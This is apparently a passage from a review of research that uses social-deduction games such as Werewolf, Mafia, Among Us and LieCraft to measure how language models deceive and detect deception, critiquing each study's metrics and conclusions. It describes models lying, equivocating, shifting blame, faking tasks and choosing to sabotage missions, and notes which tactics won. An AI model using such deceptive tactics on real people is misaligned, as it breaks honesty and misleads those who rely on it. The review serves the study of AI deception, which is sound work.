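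new suspicion = 0.7 × rating of this statement + 0.3 × old suspicion.

If a listener's suspicion of a speaker is 0.4 and the listener rates the speaker's next statement 0.9, the suspicion rises to 0.75, so the new statement counts for more than everything the speaker said before.

The werewolves won 70 games, the good side won 10, and 20 had no winner. If the group had voted someone out at random every day, the good side would have won about 23% of the time even without a seer or a doctor. The good side won less often than that, so the discussion may have misled it, although some votes in these games removed nobody.

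Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie often but detect lies only moderately well. The evidence gives this limited support because speakers labeled their own statements as honest or deceptive. Villagers labeled 71% of their statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%, because they counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. A listener who flags one of these villagers as deceptive is scored as correct, even though this doesn't help identify the werewolves.

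Detection was also weaker than the reported precision of 71–73% suggests. In the detailed counts, listeners flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, only a little better than guessing. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were deceptive. Speakers had labeled 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so flagging statements at random would reach 72% precision. The counts themselves give a precision of 77%.

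Agarwal and colleagues report conflicting figures. In the abstract, they give 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, but in the results they count 324 statements, 69% of them deceptive. They also write that listeners catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, which often escape notice, but in their table listeners flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of fabrications. Because of these conflicts, the rates are not a sound basis for comparison with other studies.

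### Beliefs before and after a discussion

Questions about roles avoid the problem of self-labeling, because the answers can be checked against the roles the program recorded. In MafiaScope, models answered such questions after every public statement. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asked them at the start of each meeting and again just before the vote. Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games of the benchmark AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us. One model filled every seat in 1,920 games, while in the other 6,798 one model played the crewmates and another the impostors.

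Each living player gives a probability that each of the others is an impostor and says how it intends to vote. Mirakhor calculates eight measures from these answers and the game records. The main ones for detection and deception are

detection score = 1 − average of (b − y)²

deception score = average suspicion of the impostor before the discussion − average suspicion afterwards.

Here b is the probability a player assigns to someone being an impostor, and y is 1 if that person is an impostor and 0 otherwise. The other six measures cover influence on votes, changes of mind, agreement within a team, accurate claims about location, unspoken coordination, and how well a player combines survival with progress towards its goal.

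In games where the same model played every seat, all 21 models tested had negative deception scores, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that crewmates on average suspected an impostor more after the discussion than before it. Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

That conclusion goes too far, because the score does not compare a lie with what would have happened without it. Suppose crewmates suspect an impostor with 20% probability before a meeting and would reach 60% if the impostor said nothing. An alibi that keeps suspicion to 35% has worked, but it scores −0.15. The score also leaves out deception before the meeting, such as pretending to do tasks. An impostor who does this well enters the meeting under little suspicion, so suspicion can hardly fall further.

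Mirakhor also describes detection as solved. The last column of this table shows the detection score a crewmate who knows the number of impostors would get by suspecting all the other players equally.

| Crewmates and impostors | Crewmates' win rate | Detection score | Score for equal suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 93.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 and 1 | 92.3% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 45.6% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
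| 5 and 2 | 65.2% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

Crewmates clearly did better than if they had suspected every other player equally in games with one impostor, but on average they did no better in games with two. Deaths before a meeting would change the last column slightly, but not enough to suggest that crewmates can reliably detect impostors when there are two.

The simulator also affects both scores. After a kill, it chooses an alibi for the impostor and offers three ready-made lies, and it rejects statements in which impostors incriminate themselves. It also alerts listeners when a player's claimed location contradicts its records. This help keeps weak models from losing through confusion, but the ready-made lies make it harder for a strong liar to stand out, and the alerts make some lies easy to catch.

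Mirakhor found that when two different models played each other, the probabilities players gave for someone being an impostor were accurate to within 0.02. This check is doubtful because only 2% to 6% of the players being judged in that data were impostors, while in the actual games at least one in five of a crewmate's fellow players is an impostor at the start. If 2% are impostors, a player who always answered "zero" would also be off by only 0.02. When one model filled every seat, the share of impostors was realistic and each model's average error was 0.05 to 0.11.

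### Ratings from wins

To test what the separate ratings for each role measure, Mirakhor compared them with the belief scores of the 20 models that played against other models. Models with higher crewmate ratings tended to have higher detection scores (a correlation of 0.81, out of a maximum of 1). For impostors, the correlation between ratings and deception scores was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.42. Two other rating methods gave similar results for impostors.

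Impostor ratings correlated somewhat more strongly (0.47) with a combined score for kills and survival. Mirakhor takes this as further evidence that winning impostors rely on something other than deception. But kills count directly towards an impostor's victory. An impostor may also survive because crewmates believed a lie, so survival and deception are harder to separate than they appear from these correlations.

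Mirakhor also tested 37 pairs of models, swapping the roles within each pair. In 26 pairs, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them. A single overall rating for each model cannot describe such results.

### When models choose whether to deceive

In most of these studies, the program assigns the evil role, so nobody learns whether a model would have chosen it. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect before each of three missions. Defectors learn what everyone chose, and they earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission and the cooperators do not correctly accuse any of them. Even five cooperators who play perfectly have about a 9% chance of playing enough harmful cards to look like saboteurs, so a defector can blame bad luck.

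Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, using the same rules in ten stories, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 95% of its missions on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20%. Every model defected sometimes.

The detection score gives more points for harder accusations. With one defector among the four other players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25, and accusing nobody earns 0.5. Accusing a player at random would earn 0.06 on average. Deception is measured by how often defectors sabotage the mission and finish ahead of the cooperators. Models with higher accusation scores also tended to succeed more often as defectors. Success rates ranged from roughly 20% to 45%.

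Olson and colleagues infer that the two skills develop together. The models faced varied opponents, which makes this inference more convincing than if each model had played only itself. However, Claude, the best defector, rarely defected. At the minimum of 30 games per story, it would have defected about 50 times in 900 missions, nearly always in the fantasy and criminal stories. It may have chosen easier occasions than a model that defected in every story.

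Being more willing to deceive did not make models more skilled. Olson and colleagues also tested open-weight models modified to stop refusing requests. These versions defected more often, especially the Gemma and DeepSeek models, but were worse at achieving their goals.

### Models compared with people

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and colleagues compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript with the roles removed and tried to name the Mafia members. It was less accurate on the agents' games, so Kao and colleagues conclude that the agents blended in better and deceived more effectively than the people did.

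Lower accuracy can also mean that the innocent players were harder to recognize. Agents running on the same model tend to write similarly whatever their role, while people differ more in how much and how carefully they speak. The reader was also an outsider who could not question anyone, so its mistakes do not show that the players were deceived.

Rahimirad and colleagues concluded from GRAIL's Avalon games that people deceive better than language models. The two results are compatible because GRAIL also used votes and mission results, which can reveal that a model is lying even when its messages are inconspicuous.

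### How models mislead

Models can often mislead others without stating a checkable falsehood. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 as every player, then used Gemini to classify the deceptive statements. Gemini classified 91.2% of them as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. One of their examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

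Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger describe as a response to social pressure. But longer games with more meetings give players more chances to speak, so the total amount of equivocation would probably rise even without that pressure. None of the types of deception predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training models to be truthful discourages false statements but not vagueness. This is plausible, but testing it would require versions of a model with and without that training.

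Engels and colleagues recorded a game of Mafia between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in which one player avoided a difficult question without lying. A villager called Emma described how a Mafia member might respond to an accusation and admitted to doing the same. Emma then asked Mary, the real Mafia member, what Mary would do differently. Mary objected that any answer, even a reasonable one, might look suspicious, and gave none.

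LieCraft's results are similar. Olson and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort successful deceptive speech into types, and it found no outright falsehoods from 10 of the 12 models. Most models mainly tried to influence other players' judgment, while the two Gemma models only shifted blame.

Studies differ in how they classify an accusation against a player the speaker knows is innocent. Olson and colleagues class an accused defector's counter-accusation as blame-shifting, while Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, count a counter-accusation as a falsehood. The same speech could therefore make a model look evasive in one study and like an outright liar in the other.

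Prompts and rules also affect how often models lie. In AmongUs-X, 17.8% of the impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi when the simulator did not check them. The share was 54.6% when the simulator checked each statement and had the impostors rewrite those that failed. Where agents made few false statements, part of the reason may be that they had little help constructing a usable lie.

Ahn and colleagues also studied deception through behavior, using a three-dimensional version of Among Us that they built in Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates. Imitating an ordinary crewmate, for example by pretending to complete a task, distinguished winning impostors from losing ones more clearly than any other group of tactics. Some of the most successful models relied mainly on this imitation, and others mainly on false claims. Meeting transcripts would leave out much of the first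 group's deception.

Werewolves' wording can differ slightly from villagers' on average without exposing any particular lie. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,404 statements by 12 models in Chinese Werewolf. They mainly compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles, such as the seer, talk about different things. The werewolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty. For certainty, the difference was about one extra match in every 1,350 words (0.074 per 100 words). The game cuts off speeches at 240 characters, so a listener could hardly use this clue.

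Another apparent clue was that the werewolves used more emotional language, but the difference nearly disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed *tai* ("too") from their word list. One werewolf had used the word to argue that two matching reports were "too much of a coincidence", not to express emotion.

People who rated 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles gave werewolves higher scores than other players for explaining too much, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and using emotional emphasis. The largest difference, for explaining too much, was 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The raters found no clear difference in how confidently the two groups made poorly supported claims.

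Five language models then saw two labeled examples from each side and guessed the speaker's side from single statements. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cui and colleagues did not check whether the statements were true, so this test measures how well models recognize werewolves, not how well they detect lies. In another test, a simple text classifier distinguished the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy. High accuracy on transcripts can therefore come from what a role has to talk about, even when both groups are on the same side.

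### Whether the balance shifts as models improve

Early evidence suggested that deceivers would gain an advantage as models improved. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), O'Gara had GPT models play a text game in which one player secretly kills the others. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it was more persuasive in discussion. The models tested are now several generations old.

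In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it.

In Mafia, Engels and colleagues found the opposite trend in models from early 2025 or earlier. They compared each model's ratings as the Mafia and as the villagers with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Both ratings rose roughly linearly with the general rating, but the villager rating rose faster.

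If these slopes differ, equal gains in general ability would shift the balance between the two sides. As an invented example, suppose each 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a model's villager rating and 60 to its Mafia rating. If two evenly matched sides each gained 200 points of general ability, the villagers' rating would rise 80 points more than the Mafia's, and their chance of winning would rise from 50% to 61%.

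The Mafia and Among Us results do not necessarily conflict. The 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested ranged from a small version of Llama 3.2 to ChatGPT-4o, and none was a reasoning model. Detection could improve faster than deception across non-reasoning models, while training in long reasoning improves deception more than detection. The evil player in Mafia also depends much more on talk than an impostor in Among Us, which has to move, kill and avoid witnesses. Better planning can therefore raise an impostor's rating even if its lies are no better.

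Team size may help explain the villagers' faster gains. All five villagers in these games used the same model, so a better villager model improved five players at once. Suppose four villagers and the Mafia member are left, three votes are enough to eliminate a player, and each villager independently picks the Mafia member 40% of the time. The villagers then eliminate the Mafia member 18% of the time. If one villager improves to 60%, this rises to 24%, but if all four do, it rises to 48%. A study that replaced one villager at a time could therefore find a much smaller benefit from the same improvement in skill.

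AmongUs-X covers the newest models with scores for both lying and detecting lies. In the games where one model filled every seat, both sides had equally capable players, so the win rate directly shows how the balance changed.

| Models | Crewmates' win rate | Detection score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, 3–4 billion parameters | 63.9% | 0.797 | −0.050 |
| Open-weight, 8 billion | 64.7% | 0.788 | −0.031 |
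| Open-weight, 26–70 billion | 83.2% | 0.831 | −0.099 |
| Seven smaller proprietary models | 77.1% | 0.833 | −0.082 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 76.7% | 0.839 | −0.096 |

Among open-weight models, crewmates won a clearly larger share of games when the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The strongest proprietary models show no further increase, although their results vary widely. Crewmates won 63% of 60 games with GPT-5.4 and 87% of 60 games with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tests of even newer models, such as the AVCORP tests and those by Yang and colleagues, measured only detection.

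Mirakhor concludes that greater capacity improves detection but not deception. The table alone cannot establish this because stronger impostors also faced stronger crewmates, so their lies could have improved even as their deception scores fell. Games between different models are a better test, and in those games detection also improved with size among open-weight models, while deception did not. The ready-made lies in AmongUs-X may still have hidden some of the stronger models' advantage at lying.

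The choice of opponents also explains why studies seem to disagree about whether good detectors are good liars. In AmongUs-X, models with high detection scores tended to do worse as impostors when the same model filled every seat. LieCraft and the Minecraft study found that models good at one role tended to be good at the other. A model that plays only against itself cannot rank highly in both roles, because every extra win as a crewmate is also an extra loss as an impostor. This constraint doesn't apply when different models play each other.

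Which side wins more often can depend on the version of the game and the models tested. Crewmates won 74% of the AmongUs-X games in which one model filled every seat, while impostors won most of Milkowski and Weninger's games with Llama 3.2. A small version of Llama 3.2 was the only model in AmongUs-X whose crewmates lost most of their single-model games. A trend across models that includes such weak ones may partly reflect basic ability to play the game. In LieCraft, models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play and sometimes announced that they were defectors.

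### Adding reasoning to the same model

Mirakhor's data also provide a more direct test of added reasoning, because GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each appear both with and without extended reasoning. Each version filled every seat in 60 games, so in any game either both sides used extended reasoning or neither did.

| Model | Crewmates' wins without reasoning | Crewmates' wins with reasoning |
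|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 48 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Detection scores rose slightly for all three models with extended reasoning, but the crewmates won about as often, taking 139 of 180 games with it and 138 of 180 without it. With this many games, a true change in the win rate of up to about 9 percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The extra reasoning was general, so an instruction to consider other players' beliefs might have had a different effect.

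Ahn and colleagues changed the agents' memory while keeping the model the same. Some agents kept a plain list of recent events, while others used a separate language-model step to update a belief about each player. Ahn and colleagues also varied planning, reflection after meetings and the prompt, which gave 16 versions of the impostor. Each version played three matches against each of two kinds of crewmate with GPT-4.1 Mini in every seat, and the same number with Qwen3.6-27B, for a total of 192 matches.

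For each of the four components, one of the two settings gave impostors a higher win rate. That alone is weak evidence, because one of two settings will usually come out ahead by chance. Crewmates with the belief-tracking memory decided one step at a time, while those with the plain list also followed a long-term plan, so either the memory or the planning could explain a difference in how many impostors they caught.
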